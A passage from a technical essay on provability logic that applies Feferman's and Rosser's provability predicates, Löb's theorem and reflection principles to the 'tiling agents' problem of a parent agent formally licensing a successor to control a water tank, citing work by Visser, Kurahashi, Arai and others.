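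If the parent had the successor's finished proof of A(b), it could find the largest code n of any axiom used, prove that PAₙ is consistent, and so prove F(A(b)). Visser shows that PA can prove this always works, in the sense that PA proves Prov(φ) → Prov(F(φ)). But before the handover the parent has no proof to inspect. It can conclude only that if the successor acts, then PA proves F(A(b)). To get from there to F(A(b)), it would need ordinary reflection for the sentence F(A(b)), and by Löb's theorem, PA proves that reflection only if it already proves F(A(b)).

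One repair is to give the parent the consistency of PA as an extra axiom and leave the successor with PA. The parent can then prove the missing step for every φ and license the successor for Π1 goals. But the extra axiom directly gives Π1 reflection for ordinary provability, by the equivalence that Pianigiani describes, so F is not needed. The successor lacks the axiom, so it cannot license another successor in the same way.

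The second repair is to fix a number n and program the successor to reject any proof that uses an axiom with a code above n. PA proves that PAₙ is consistent, and it also proves reflection for PAₙ for every sentence. The parent can therefore license such a successor for all three tank goals, again without F. But once n is large enough for PAₙ to contain a modest amount of arithmetic, PAₙ cannot prove its own consistency, so this successor must hold the next one to a smaller n. The result is again a descending sequence of theories, this time inside PA, and it is finite because n is a natural number.

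### The valve test fails the other way round

For some Σ1 goals the missing step is available, and then reflection fails. An example is the earlier controller, which runs the valve test only at a step that codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. Let σ be "this controller eventually runs the test". PA proves that σ is equivalent to the inconsistency of PA.

PA also proves Prov(σ) → F(σ), by cases. If PA is consistent, Prov and F agree. If PA is inconsistent, σ is a true Σ1 sentence, and every true Σ1 sentence is Feferman-provable. A parent considering whether to put this controller in charge can therefore infer F(σ) from an ordinary proof of σ, although PA does not prove σ.

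If PA also proved F(σ) → σ, the two implications would give Prov(σ) → σ, and PA would prove σ by Löb's theorem. But σ is false and PA proves only truths. So F fails the reflection test for Σ1 goals when the controller will wait forever. The two tests must be applied to the same sentence because a predicate can pass each test for some sentences that PA does not prove, but by Löb's theorem, no predicate can pass both for the same unprovable sentence.

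### Would another system with built-in consistency do better?

Visser treats F as one of a family of systems with built-in consistency. They have the same theorems as PA, but each includes a procedure for correcting itself if a contradiction appears. He calls a predicate P "precocious" if it has five properties of F: necessitation, D2, a provable statement that no contradiction is provable, the provability of true Σ1 sentences, and the theorem Prov(φ) → Prov(P(φ)). The first four are enough for Π1 reflection. The argument from Löb's theorem then applies to every precocious predicate, however its correction procedure works.

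Visser's modified Feferman system goes through the proofs of PA in order and keeps each conclusion that is consistent with those it has already kept. If PA were inconsistent, this system would decide every sentence, keeping either φ or ¬φ, which F need not do. Visser gives a modal logic for the modified predicate together with ordinary provability. He proves that the logic is complete for a class of finite models, but leaves open whether it contains every modal principle that PA proves about the two predicates.

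The logic of F itself is less well understood. Franco Montagna began its study in the 1970s. He asked whether all sentences δ satisfying δ ↔ ¬F(δ) are equivalent in PA, as the corresponding sentences for Prov are. Visser still listed the question as open in 1989, though he showed that the modified predicate has infinitely many inequivalent sentences of this kind. Kurahashi (2018), in *Rosser provability and normal modal logics*, reports that the provability logic of F includes KD, whose principles are necessitation, D2 and "no contradiction is provable". He adds that no one had yet found the exact axioms of F's logic.

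There is an exact answer for a near relative. Shavrukov's *A smart child of Peano's* (1994) replaces the sets PAₙ with the theories IΣₙ, which restrict induction to formulas of bounded complexity. His predicate holds of φ when some IΣₙ is consistent and proves φ. Its logic, as Kurahashi states it, is KD plus one axiom:

□p → □((□q → q) ∨ □p)

D3 is □p → □□p. Under Shavrukov's weaker axiom, if p is provable, then it is provable that either p is provable or reflection holds for q. The axiom doesn't help a parent that starts from an ordinary proof, because each □ in it stands for the nonstandard predicate.

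The principles that mix the two kinds of provability bear more directly on the parent's problem. One of them, which follows from laws that Visser establishes for F, strengthens Löb's theorem: PA proves F(Prov(φ) → φ) → F(φ). If reflection for φ is Feferman-provable, it is also provable in the ordinary sense, so by Löb's theorem φ is provable. The sentence "φ is provable" is then a true Σ1 sentence, so it is Feferman-provable, and D2 gives F(φ). Moving the parent's whole argument inside F would therefore not help, because the parent would get reflection for its successor's ordinary proofs of φ only where it already had F(φ).

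Another way to build in consistency is to weaken the arithmetic and leave the notion of proof unchanged. In *Self-Verifying Axiom Systems, the Incompleteness Theorem and Related Reflection Principles*, Willard studies theories that do not prove that every pair of numbers has a product. Such theories can verify their own consistency for certain restricted kinds of proof, or for ordinary proofs if they do not prove that every pair has a sum either. Even these theories do not prove what Willard calls their canonical reflection principle. They are also much weaker than PA, so a parent that needs PA to reason about its tank cannot use them.

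### Could the successor check Feferman's condition itself?

The parent's difficulty arises because its successor looks only for ordinary proofs. Programming the successor to act only when F holds of the action sentence would make takes(b) → F(A(b)) a simple fact about the program. But F(A(b)) requires the consistency of some PAₙ that proves A(b), which is a claim about infinitely many possible proofs, so no finite search for a contradiction can establish it.

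The program could instead require a proof in PA that PAₙ is consistent. Since PA is reflexive, such a proof always exists, and the successor loses none of its conclusions. However, the parent learns only that PA proves F(A(b)), which it could already derive from an ordinary proof. The successor also cannot certify all the axioms with one small, well-understood theory, so the certificates have to draw on ever more of PA. By a theorem that Feferman adds in his later account, if a single finite part of PA could prove, for each axiom, that it satisfies the condition, PA would not prove the consistency statement for F.

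A program can accept proofs provisionally, and Visser describes F this way. The program lists the proofs of PA one after another. When a proof of a contradiction appears, it finds the axiom with the largest code in that proof and scratches out every proof that uses this axiom or a later one. It continues with the remaining axioms and does the same at the next contradiction. A proof is stable if it appears on the list and is never scratched out, and F holds of exactly the conclusions of stable proofs. Visser notes that someone who does not know that PA is consistent cannot predict when a proof is stable.

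PA is consistent, so the successor never withdraws anything it has accepted, but the parent cannot prove this. As far as the parent can prove, the successor might accept a proof that opening the inlet fully is safe, send the command, and find a contradiction a thousand steps later. It can then withdraw the proof, but the tank has already overflowed, and a single overflow violates the goal that the level never exceeds 100.

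For a more forgiving goal, self-correction does give the parent something. (This argument, too, applies Visser's procedure to a case he does not discuss.) Suppose that an overflow does no lasting damage and the goal is only that from some step on, the level stays at or below 100. At each step, the successor chooses an inlet setting for which it holds a proof, not yet scratched out, that the level will never exceed 100 from the next step on if the inlet stays at that setting. If it has no such proof, it closes the inlet and the tank drains. The parent can reason in PA as follows:

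1. The successor scratches out proofs only finitely often. The first contradiction leaves it with finitely many axioms, and each further contradiction removes at least one of them.
2. After the last time, every proof it still holds is stable, so F holds of the conclusion.
3. These conclusions are Π1, so by reflection for F they are true.
4. From then on, each setting that the successor chooses brings the level to 100 or below at the next step, and closing the inlet lowers a level that is too high. So the level eventually falls to 100 or below and stays there.

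The parent can therefore approve a successor that uses the same theory, without a separate proof for each setting. This argument would not work for a successor that never retracts a proof, because the parent cannot rule out that PA is inconsistent and that such a successor would keep acting on bad proofs forever. However, the parent has no bound on when the mistakes end, and an action that destroys the tank would make later corrections worthless.

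The successor also cannot use this argument to license another successor of the same design. It acts only on Π1 conclusions, such as "the level never exceeds 100". The argument would give it only "from some step on, the level never exceeds 100", which is weaker and not Π1, so its rule would not let it act on that conclusion. Loosening the rule to accept conclusions of the weaker form would not help, because every Σ1 sentence is equivalent to one of that form, and the valve test showed that F lacks reflection for Σ1 sentences.

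## What does a Rosser-style predicate let an agent prove about its successor?

A successor cannot verify Feferman's condition, because the consistency of a set of axioms is a claim about infinitely many proofs. A program can check the condition in Rosser's predicate in finitely many steps. A parent can therefore prove that its successor acts only when the predicate holds, and that the successor never acts on a claim that T refutes. But the parent cannot prove reflection for all Π1 goals or for all Σ1 goals. For at least one Rosser predicate, it can prove reflection only for sentences that T already proves or refutes.

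### Proof before refutation

Imagine all proofs in T as one infinite list, and write Prf(φ, y) for "the proof at place y proves φ". In the usual list, the place of a proof is its code number. Rosser's predicate is:

R(φ): there is a y such that Prf(φ, y), and there is no z ≤ y such that Prf(¬φ, z).

R(φ) means that φ has a proof with no proof of ¬φ at or before it. Since T is consistent, the negation of a theorem has no proof, so R holds of exactly the theorems of T. Like Prov, R is Σ1.

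Necessitation holds because checking the clause takes finitely many steps. If the proof of φ is at place p, PA can check the places up to p, verify that none has a proof of ¬φ, and conclude R(φ). If T instead refutes φ, with the proof of ¬φ at place p, PA can verify that no proof of φ occurs at or before p. Any proof of φ would then come after the proof of ¬φ, so PA proves ¬R(φ). *Modal logical aspects of provability predicates and consistency statements* (Kogure and Kurahashi, 2025) calls this the Rosser rule: if T proves ¬φ, then T proves ¬R(φ).

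When φ is 0 ≠ 0, the rule gives ¬R(0 ≠ 0), which is Löb's consistency statement for R. R gives such a result for every sentence that T refutes, while Mostowski's predicate gives it for one formula. If the list of T's proofs began with a proof of 0 ≠ 0, PA would prove R(0 ≠ 0) instead. A proof of ¬R(0 ≠ 0) therefore shows that no proof of 0 ≠ 0 comes early in the list, but it doesn't rule out a later one.

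The stronger consistency statements depend on whether ¬¬φ counts as the same formula as φ. Arai (1990), in *Derivability Conditions on Rosser's Provability Predicates*, treats them as the same. Then R(φ) and R(¬φ) cannot both hold, because R(φ) requires a proof of φ before any proof of ¬φ, and R(¬φ) requires the reverse order. PA proves this for all φ at once. Without Arai's convention, R(¬φ) excludes only an earlier proof of ¬¬φ, and Kurahashi constructs a Rosser predicate for which T does not prove even the schema.

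A successor can check R directly. When it finds a proof of A(b), it searches the list up to that point and sends the command only if it finds no proof of ¬A(b). The parent can prove takes(b) → R(A(b)) from the successor's program, so R passes the behaviour test. The argument from Löb's theorem that ruled out Feferman's predicate does not apply, because that argument concerned a successor that accepts any ordinary proof.

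With the usual list, however, the check is impractical. If the code of a proof has 1,000 binary digits, at least 2⁹⁹⁹ numbers come before it. The successor could instead log the proofs it finds and use the log as the list, so it would only have to check the log's earlier entries. The log must eventually contain a proof of every theorem, so the successor has to run a mechanical search alongside its cleverer methods.

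### The order of proofs matters to the parent

If T is consistent, R holds of the same sentences whatever order the proofs are listed in. But T does not prove its own consistency. If T were inconsistent, every sentence and its negation would have proofs, and R(φ) would depend on whether a proof of φ or of its negation came first. Anything the parent proves about R in T must also hold in that case.

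Two lists of the same theorems can therefore give Rosser predicates that obey different laws, even when PA proves that the same sentences appear on both. A parent that has proved something useful about one list cannot assume it holds for a successor that uses another, so the parent must know which list the successor uses. If the successor keeps a log, the parent must know how the successor searches for proofs.

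Kurahashi proves that the only principles common to all Rosser predicates are those of the logic NR, which adds the Rosser rule to the pure logic of necessitation. Any other principle the parent might want, such as being able to combine two conclusions, depends on the order in which proofs are listed.

### Combining conclusions or passing them on

T proves ¬R(0 ≠ 0), which would be unprovable if R had D1, D2 and D3. R has D1, so no Rosser predicate has both D2 and D3. With D2, the parent can combine conclusions by inferring R(ψ) from R(φ → ψ) and R(φ). With D3, it can infer from R(φ) that R(φ) is Rosser-provable, which it needs when it reasons about one successor that reports the conclusions of another.

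Georg Kreisel and Gaisi Takeuti asked whether Rosser predicates satisfy D2, and the answer again depends on the list. David Guaspari and Robert Solovay's 1979 work yields Rosser predicates that satisfy neither D2 nor D3. Claudio Bernardi and Franco Montagna, and independently Arai, built Rosser predicates that satisfy D2, and Arai also built one that satisfies D3. Kurahashi reports Montagna's theorem that, for the usual list, T does not prove D2 as a single statement about all formulas.

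Arai's construction obtains D2 by changing only the order in which theorems are listed. It lists the theorems as usual until they contradict each other by propositional logic. It then fixes an assignment of truth values that makes all the formulas before that point true, and lists the remaining formulas so that each formula that is true under the assignment comes before its negation. From then on, "Rosser-provable" means "true under the assignment". If φ → ψ and φ are both true under an assignment, so is ψ, and D2 follows. Since T is consistent, the contradiction never appears and the rearrangement never happens, but T cannot prove this.

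Arai uses a different rearrangement for D3. Roughly, once a contradiction has appeared, the list gives each formula θ together with the sentence R(θ), so that R(θ) comes before its negation whenever D3 requires it.

A parent that chooses D3 loses more than D2. Kogure and Kurahashi's overview includes a theorem that a predicate with D3 and the Rosser rule cannot combine two conclusions even with "and". The proof is short. Suppose that T always proves R(φ ∧ ψ) from R(φ) and R(ψ), and let δ be a sentence such that T proves δ ↔ ¬R(δ). T then proves each of the following:

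1. R(δ) → R(R(δ)), by D3.
2. R(δ) → R(δ ∧ R(δ)), by combining δ with R(δ).
3. ¬R(δ ∧ R(δ)), by the Rosser rule, because T refutes δ ∧ R(δ).
4. ¬R(δ), from 2 and 3.
As in the limit from necessitation, line 4 leads to δ and then to R(δ), a contradiction. *Modal logics of conjunctively closed provability predicates* (2026) points out that Mostowski's predicate does have both D3 and closure under "and". It escapes the contradiction because it does not satisfy the Rosser rule, so line 3 is not available.

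The missing laws matter only when the parent reasons in advance. Suppose a successor has proved "if the drain is open, the level stays below 100" and "the drain is open". It can combine the two proofs into one proof that the level stays below 100, then check R for that conclusion. Similarly, if R(φ) is true, it is a true Σ1 sentence, so T proves it, and necessitation gives R(R(φ)). But a parent that knows only that the successor will have some Rosser-provable premises needs D2 to draw the first inference and D3 to draw the second.

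Choosing D2 also has a drawback. Kurahashi shows that if T proves D2 uniformly, as it does for Arai's predicate, then the uniform version of necessitation fails, so for some φ, T proves "for every n, φ(n)" but not "for every n, φ(n) is Rosser-provable". A parent that has proved a law about every step of the tank can then be unable to prove that its successor could prove every instance.

Kurahashi studies Rosser predicates that satisfy D2 and finds a partial substitute for D3. For some of these predicates, T proves R(¬φ) → R(¬R(φ)), which means that if the successor has refuted φ, it can also prove that φ is not Rosser-provable. This lets one agent pass refutations, but not proofs, to another.

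### A licence for questions the parent has settled

The Rosser rule gives the parent something that ordinary provability does not. The tank arguments from here on apply the logicians' theorems to a case the logicians do not discuss. Suppose the inlet has five settings. For each setting b and each level L from 0 to 100, let B(b, L) be the sentence "starting from level L, the level never exceeds 100 as long as the inlet stays at b". The successor may change to setting b at level L only if R holds of B(b, L). Otherwise it leaves the inlet as it is.

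There are 505 of these sentences, and T proves or refutes each one. The law determines the next level from the current level and the setting, so after at most 101 steps the level has either exceeded 100 or returned to an earlier value. If it has returned, the same levels repeat forever.

The parent can now prove R(B(b, L)) → B(b, L) in every case. If B(b, L) is true, T proves it. If it is false, T refutes it, and the Rosser rule gives ¬R(B(b, L)), so the successor never makes that change. If the inlet is at a safe setting at the handover, induction on the steps shows that the level never exceeds 100. If the successor accepted ordinary proofs, this argument would fail for the false sentences, because there is no sentence that T proves to be unprovable.

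However, the parent itself has done all the work of ruling out unsafe cases. If the successor uses a log, the parent can put its refutations of those cases at the beginning. The Rosser check then amounts to a blacklist of commands, which the parent could write without any provability predicate.

The method also depends on the tank being simple. If the law uses the step number, for example because a pump follows a timetable, the levels need not repeat, and T may leave some of the sentences undecided. A successor that can write new programs needs to know whether the level stays at or below 100 under each possible program, and the parent cannot settle infinitely many such questions one at a time. In both cases the parent needs reflection for sentences it has not settled.

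### Reflection fails for Π1 and Σ1 goals

Since R has necessitation, the limit from necessitation applies, and T does not prove R(δ) → δ. Since R is Σ1, δ is Π1. R therefore fails the reflection test for Π1 sentences, which include the goal of never overflowing.

Consistency and provable Σ1-completeness would together give Π1 reflection, but Kurahashi shows that no Rosser predicate has provable Σ1-completeness. He uses a Σ1 sentence σ that T proves equivalent to "there is an x such that Prf(¬σ, x), and there is no y < x such that Prf(σ, y)", which means that ¬σ is proved before σ.

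Reflection for σ fails as well. The derivation below seems to have no published source, but it agrees with a theorem that Kurahashi (2014) states in *Rosser-type Henkin sentences and local reflection principles*. According to that theorem, T does not prove Rosser reflection for all Σ1 sentences even if one adds Rosser reflection for all Π1 sentences as axioms. Suppose that T proves R(σ) → σ. T then proves each of the following:

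1. R(σ) → ¬σ. If R(σ) holds, a proof of σ comes before any proof of ¬σ, which is the opposite of what σ requires.
2. R(σ) → σ, by the assumption.
3. ¬R(σ), from 1 and 2.
4. Prov(σ) → σ. If σ has a proof, then by 3 a proof of ¬σ comes at or before the earliest one. It cannot be at the same place, because each proof proves only one sentence, so it comes earlier and σ is true.
5. σ, from 4 by Löb's theorem.
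6. R(σ), from 5 by necessitation.

Lines 3 and 6 contradict each other, so T does not prove R(σ) → σ. Line 5 uses Löb's theorem for ordinary provability, although R is not the ordinary predicate.

In the tank example, σ can be the goal of completing the valve test. The controller runs the test at step n exactly when item n on the list is a proof that the controller will never run the test, and no earlier item is a proof that it will. No choice of list gives the parent reflection for all Σ1 goals, because such a σ can be constructed for any list.

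### Do only artificial goals cause trouble?

Both counterexamples refer to themselves, but practical goals rarely refer to their own proofs. So one might hope that reflection holds for ordinary goals and that the parent can ignore the exceptions.

Reflection can also fail for a sentence that doesn't refer to itself. Let T be PA, and take the earlier controller that runs the valve test only at a step that codes a proof of 0 = 1 in PA. Let τ be "this controller eventually runs the test". If PA proved R(τ) → τ, it would also prove Prov(τ) → τ, by the same two cases as for Feferman's predicate. By Löb's theorem, PA would then prove τ, which is false. So reflection fails for this controller whichever list the Rosser predicate uses.

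This controller still mentions proofs, which ordinary ones do not. A theorem of Kurahashi's removes that restriction for some lists. He proves that there is a Rosser predicate R such that, for every sentence φ:

If T proves R(φ) → φ, then T proves φ or T proves ¬φ.

Conversely, for every Rosser predicate R, T proves reflection, R(φ) → φ, for each sentence φ that it decides. If T proves φ, reflection follows trivially, and if T refutes φ, it follows because the Rosser rule gives ¬R(φ). So for Kurahashi's predicate, T proves reflection for exactly the sentences it decides. The parent therefore cannot prove reflection for a goal that T leaves undecided, even if the goal is natural and doesn't mention proofs.

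By Löb's theorem, T proves ordinary reflection only for the sentences that it proves. Kurahashi's predicate adds only the sentences that T refutes. A parent using this predicate could approve the successor with the 505 sentences, but could not use reflection to rely on an answer to any question that T leaves open.

Some other Rosser predicates let the parent prove reflection for particular sentences that T does not decide. With the standard predicate, if T proves φ ↔ Prov(φ), it proves φ by Löb's theorem. With a Rosser predicate R, T proves φ ↔ R(φ) for every φ that it proves or refutes. Kurahashi shows that for some Rosser predicates, T also proves this equivalence for some undecided sentences. Reflection for φ, R(φ) → φ, follows directly from the equivalence.

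He also determines which Σ1 sentences can have this property. A Σ1 sentence φ is equivalent to its own Rosser-provability, for some list of T's theorems, exactly when there is another Σ1 sentence ψ such that PA proves two things:

- φ and ψ are not both true.
- If T proves or refutes φ, then φ or ψ is true.

The negation of δ meets this condition. If T proves δ ↔ ¬R(δ) for one list, then another list has a Rosser predicate R′ for which T proves ¬δ ↔ R′(¬δ). But τ cannot meet it, because reflection for τ fails however the list is ordered.

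A designer who knows the goal in advance could therefore sometimes choose a list that suits it. But the second requirement ties the truth of the goal to whether T can decide it, and it is hard to see why an ordinary valve test would satisfy this. A list chosen for one goal also gives no assurance about the next, so the method is of little use when the parent does not know its successor's tasks.

With some specially built Rosser predicates, T can prove reflection for all Δ0 sentences in a single statement. This is compatible with Kurahashi's theorem because T decides every Δ0 sentence.

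### Could the parent add Rosser reflection as axioms?

If T does not prove Rosser reflection, a designer can give the parent a stronger theory that adds every sentence R(φ) → φ to T as an axiom. Here R is the Rosser predicate of T, and the successor still uses T. If all theorems of T are true, so are the new axioms. The parent can then prove both lines of its argument and license the successor for any goal, including the valve test.

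The Rosser reflection axioms R(φ) → φ are no stronger than the ordinary reflection axioms Prov(φ) → φ, because R(φ) implies Prov(φ). Goryachev (1989), in *Arithmetic with a local reflection principle for Rosser provability formulas*, showed that the two sets of axioms are equivalent over T exactly when T with Rosser reflection proves the ordinary consistency of T.

Rosser reflection and ordinary reflection for T are equivalent over T exactly when T plus Rosser reflection proves that T is consistent. If they are equivalent, Rosser reflection implies consistency because ordinary reflection for 0 = 1 does. Conversely, if T is consistent, the Rosser predicate R and the ordinary provability predicate Prov agree, so once the enlarged theory proves T's consistency, it can replace R with Prov in every reflection axiom.

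The list again determines which case applies. Goryachev gave a Rosser predicate for which the two kinds of reflection are equivalent, and Kurahashi later gave one for which the Rosser version is strictly weaker. Kurahashi's proof, which solves a problem Shavrukov posed in 1991, produces a list about which T proves hardly any facts of the form "if φ has a proof, then ψ has one that comes no later". T proves a disjunction of such facts along a chain of different sentences only if it proves one of the sentences.

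With Kurahashi's list, the parent can approve a successor for any goal without being able to prove that the successor's theory is consistent. This is possible because the successor does not act on every proof it finds. Even if T were inconsistent, the axioms would still require every sentence that comes before its negation on the list to be true. The designer assumes less than someone who adds ordinary reflection, but still assumes more than T.

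A designer whose goals all belong to one class of sentences might add reflection only for that class. Kogure and Kurahashi (2023), in *On the conservation results for local reflection principles*, state Goryachev's criterion for each class separately. For example, Rosser and ordinary reflection for Π1 sentences are equivalent exactly when T plus Π1 Rosser reflection proves the consistency of T. It is not enough for T plus full Rosser reflection to prove it, because for each class they construct a Rosser predicate whose full reflection proves consistency but whose reflection for that class does not.

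If R has D2, a parent interested only in Σ1 conclusions loses nothing by adding reflection for Σ1 sentences alone instead of full reflection. Lev Beklemishev proved that, for ordinary provability, full reflection yields no Σ1 conclusions beyond those that follow from reflection for Σ1 sentences. Kogure and Kurahashi extend this result to every Σ1 provability predicate with D2, and they find Rosser predicates for which similar results fail.

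For ordinary provability, Σ1 reflection implies the consistency of T and hence Π1 reflection, so a parent that trusts its successor's proofs about valve tests must also trust its proofs about overflowing. Kurahashi shows that for Rosser provability, whether Σ1 reflection implies Π1 reflection also depends on the list, so with some lists a parent can trust the proofs about valve tests without trusting those about overflowing.

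None of these choices lets the handover repeat indefinitely. A successor that uses T lacks the new axioms. If it uses T′, the theory T with those axioms, its Rosser predicate has to be about proofs in T′. The limit from necessitation then applies to T′, so T′ does not prove reflection for the new predicate on some Π1 sentence. Adding the missing reflection axioms gives a theory T″, and the same question arises for T″.

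The successors again use a descending sequence of theories, but with a suitable list, each theory may assume less about the one below it than it would with ordinary reflection.

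## Can a specially built Rosser predicate give trust in checkable conclusions?

A parent can rely on a Rosser check for every sentence it has already settled, but then it has done the successor's work itself. One specially built Rosser predicate spares the parent this work when the claims are checkable. In *Rosser provability and the second incompleteness theorem*, Kurahashi constructs a Rosser predicate R for which PA proves reflection for all Δ0 sentences in a single statement:

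For every x, if x is a Δ0 sentence and R(x), then True(x).

True is a formula of arithmetic that gives the truth value of a Δ0 sentence by evaluating it. PA can define truth for Δ0 sentences, though not for all sentences of arithmetic.

### Why the single statement matters

For any Rosser predicate, T proves each instance of this statement separately. But to use the instances, the parent must know which sentences will come up and evaluate them one by one. The single statement also covers sentences the parent has never seen.

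For ordinary provability, T cannot prove the single statement, because one of its instances is "if 0 = 1 is provable, then 0 = 1", which amounts to the consistency of T. Consistency also implies the statement. *Local reflection, definable elements and 1-provability* (Kolmakov, 2019) states that uniform reflection for Δ0 sentences is equivalent to uniform reflection for Π1 sentences, and *Positive provability logic for uniform reflection principles* (2013) notes that PA proves the Π1 version equivalent to consistency.

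With ordinary provability, Δ0 reflection gives Π1 reflection. If "for every n, S(n)" is provable, then so is each S(n), and Δ0 reflection shows that each S(n) is true. With R in place of ordinary provability, T cannot always infer that R holds of each S(n) from R's holding of "for every n, S(n)", because T would then have reflection for every Π1 sentence, which no Rosser predicate allows. For example, when the tank is wired to overflow at a witness for R's holding of its own goal, T cannot get from "R holds of 'the level never exceeds 100'" to "for every n, R holds of 'the level at step n is at most 100'".

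In the same paper, Kurahashi constructs a second Rosser predicate for which T can take this half-step with every formula. It follows, though he does not say so, that T does not prove the single statement for this predicate, even though it proves every instance. So a designer who wants reflection for all checkable claims at once must choose the list of proofs carefully, and gives up something else by doing so.

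### A list that gets the checkable sentences right

Kurahashi starts from Arai's method of reordering the theorems by a truth assignment and also requires the assignment to give every Δ0 sentence its actual truth value.

An assignment is good at stage m if it meets three conditions. It assigns true or false to each formula with code at most m, following the usual rules for "and" and "not". It assigns true to every formula that has a proof with code at most m. And it assigns true to a Δ0 sentence exactly when the sentence is true. (Kurahashi adds a condition on universal sentences, which he needs only for the second predicate.) Each stage involves finitely many formulas, so a program can determine whether a good assignment exists.

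The program that produces the list works as follows:

1. At stage m, it looks for a good assignment. If there is one and m codes a proof, it lists the formula that m proves. Then it goes on to stage m + 1.
2. If there is none, it stops listing proofs and takes the first good assignment from stage m − 1. It extends this assignment to all formulas. New Δ0 sentences get their actual truth values, other new formulas that are atomic or begin with "for every" count as true, and the rules for "and" and "not" settle the rest.
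3. It then lists every formula, in an order that puts each formula that is true under the extended assignment before its negation, and each false one after its negation.

PA proves that T's consistency is equivalent to the existence of a good assignment at every stage. If T is inconsistent, some stage includes proofs of both 0 = 0 and 0 ≠ 0, and no assignment can make both true. If T is consistent, one can extend it to a consistent theory that decides every sentence, and call a formula true when that theory contains it. This assignment gives the Δ0 sentences their correct truth values because T already proves the true ones and refutes the false ones.

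As in Arai's construction, the rearrangement never happens, so the list is the ordinary list of proofs. If steps 2 and 3 did occur, T would be inconsistent and every formula would be a theorem, so a list of all formulas would still be a correct list of theorems. R would then hold of exactly the formulas true under the extended assignment.

PA proves three general facts about R, with a separate argument for each of the two cases: R obeys D2, it holds of every true Δ0 sentence, and it never holds of both a formula and its negation. The third fact is Hilbert and Bernays's consistency statement, and here it does not depend on Arai's convention about double negation. Reflection follows by a short argument that Kurahashi credits to the paper's referee. If S is a false Δ0 sentence, then ¬S is a true Δ0 sentence, so R(¬S) holds and, by the third fact, R(S) does not.

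### Licensing the 1,000-step controller

Kurahashi's paper is pure logic, and neither the tank argument that follows nor the assessment of it seems to have a published source.

The goal is to keep the level below 100 through step 1,000. The inlet has five settings, and the law may now depend on the step number. A plan is a list of settings, one for each remaining step. There are 5¹⁰⁰⁰ plans for the whole run, or about 10⁶⁹⁹, so the parent cannot evaluate them all beforehand, although it could evaluate all 505 sentences for the simpler tank.

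Let S(p, L, t) be the sentence "if the level is L at step t and the inlet follows plan p from then on, the level stays below 100 through step 1,000". This Δ0 sentence mentions the law and the plan but not the successor's program, so one can evaluate it without predicting the successor's later decisions. The successor starts with a plan that the parent has checked, such as keeping the inlet closed, and always follows its current plan. It may switch to plan p only after finding S(p, L, t) on Kurahashi's list with no earlier entry for the negation.

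The parent can then prove each of the following in PA:

1. If the successor switches to p at step t and level L, then R(S(p, L, t)). This comes from reading its program.
2. For every p, L and t, if R(S(p, L, t)), then S(p, L, t). This is the single reflection statement.
3. Every plan to which the successor switches would keep the level below 100 through step 1,000 if the successor stayed with it. This follows from 1 and 2.
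4. At every step, the rest of the plan in force would keep the level below 100 through step 1,000. The first plan does, following such a plan for one step leaves a remainder that does, and by 3 so does any new plan.
5. If the parent starts the successor, the level stays below 100 through step 1,000. This follows from 4, because a plan with this property requires the current level to be below 100 as well.

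R therefore passes the behaviour test and the reflection test for this goal. The parent did not have to evaluate any plan except the first, or know which plans the successor would consider. The same proof works with any deadline in place of 1,000 and any theory T that contains PA.

LessWrong's *tiling agents* describes trust in this setting as the ability to formally prove that later agents' conclusions will be true. By that definition, the parent trusts its successor's conclusions about plans.

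### The check repeats the calculation

Line 2 is provable because the list evaluates Δ0 sentences. Suppose the successor has an ordinary proof of S(p, L, t), with code y. To learn whether this proof appears on the list at place y, the successor must establish that a good assignment exists at stage y. The code of a proof is at least as large as the code of its conclusion, so S(p, L, t) is among the sentences to which a good assignment must give the right value. The successor therefore has to work out whether S(p, L, t) is true before it can use the proof.

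A proof in T that a good assignment exists at stage y can't replace the evaluation because, as with Feferman's condition, the parent would learn only that the claim is provable. The parent also can't prove that the evaluation is redundant, because if PA proved that every ordinary proof passes, it would prove that T is consistent.

A successor without any provability predicate could do the same job. It would switch to p only after running the law under p up to step 1,000 and finding every level below 100. The parent proves from the program that this calculation is correct, which gives line 3 immediately, and lines 4 and 5 follow as before. The successor can still use theorem proving or guesswork to find promising plans, since the calculation rules out any bad one.

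This successor also does far less computation, running at most 1,000 steps for each plan. Checking R by the definition requires finding an assignment for every formula with code up to y and evaluating all the Δ0 sentences among them. If y has 1,000 binary digits, the formulas' codes go up to about 2¹⁰⁰⁰. A successor that built its list from a log of its own proofs might need to consider fewer formulas, but if the list satisfies Kurahashi's condition on Δ0 sentences, the successor would still have to evaluate the Δ0 sentence about its plan.

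For checkable claims, R adds nothing to what the parent can prove about the simpler successor, because PA proves that R holds of a Δ0 sentence exactly when True does.

R also applies to sentences outside the class, and D2 connects those to checkable ones. Let θ be a general law such as "with the drain open, the level never exceeds 100", and let S be a checkable claim about the tank. If R(θ) and R(θ → S) both hold, the parent can infer R(S) and then S, although it has no reflection for θ. True doesn't allow this inference because it applies only to Δ0 sentences. But the successor saves no work this way. S is part of θ → S and so has a smaller code, which means the successor has already evaluated S by the time it has checked R(θ → S) on the list.

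### When a proof is much shorter than the calculation

Delegation still has some value when the successor recalculates everything. The parent can be a slow machine that never runs a plan to the end, while a faster successor runs thousands. The parent trusts an evaluator that it has shown to be correct. *escaping the loebian obstacle* describes a more ambitious kind of delegation, in which an agent leaves proofs to subordinates with more computing power and accepts their results.

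The difference appears when the deadline is far away. Suppose the goal is to keep the level below 100 for 10¹⁰⁰ steps, and the plan is a rule, such as leaving the drain open and the inlet at its lowest setting. The sentence is still Δ0. A proof by induction might take one page, but no computer could run the law for that many steps. Under Kurahashi's predicate, a successor that has found the proof cannot act on it, because it cannot finish the evaluation that the list requires. The simpler successor cannot act either. A successor that accepted ordinary proofs would act, but a parent using the same theory could not license it.

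The parent can avoid the evaluation if it limits the size of the successor's proofs. *Implicit Commitment in a General Setting* (2023) calls a sentence that rules out proofs of 0 = 1 smaller than a given number n a "restricted consistency statement". The parent needs the corresponding claim about reflection, that no proof with code below n concludes with a false Δ0 sentence. For each n, this is a true claim about finitely many proofs, and T proves it. The parent can then license a successor that accepts ordinary proofs with codes below n without recalculating their conclusions.

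The most direct proof of this claim checks every number below n, so its code is much larger than n. A successor that may use only proofs with codes below n therefore cannot use that proof to approve another successor with the same limit. In the infinite sequence of theories that Fallenstein and Soares report, each parent can rely on an ordinary proof of any length in its successor's theory when the conclusion is Δ0 or Π1. Each theory therefore proves that the next one is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, the next theory cannot prove its own consistency, so the theories lose consistency strength at every handover, although the sequence never ends.

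### Handing over again before the deadline

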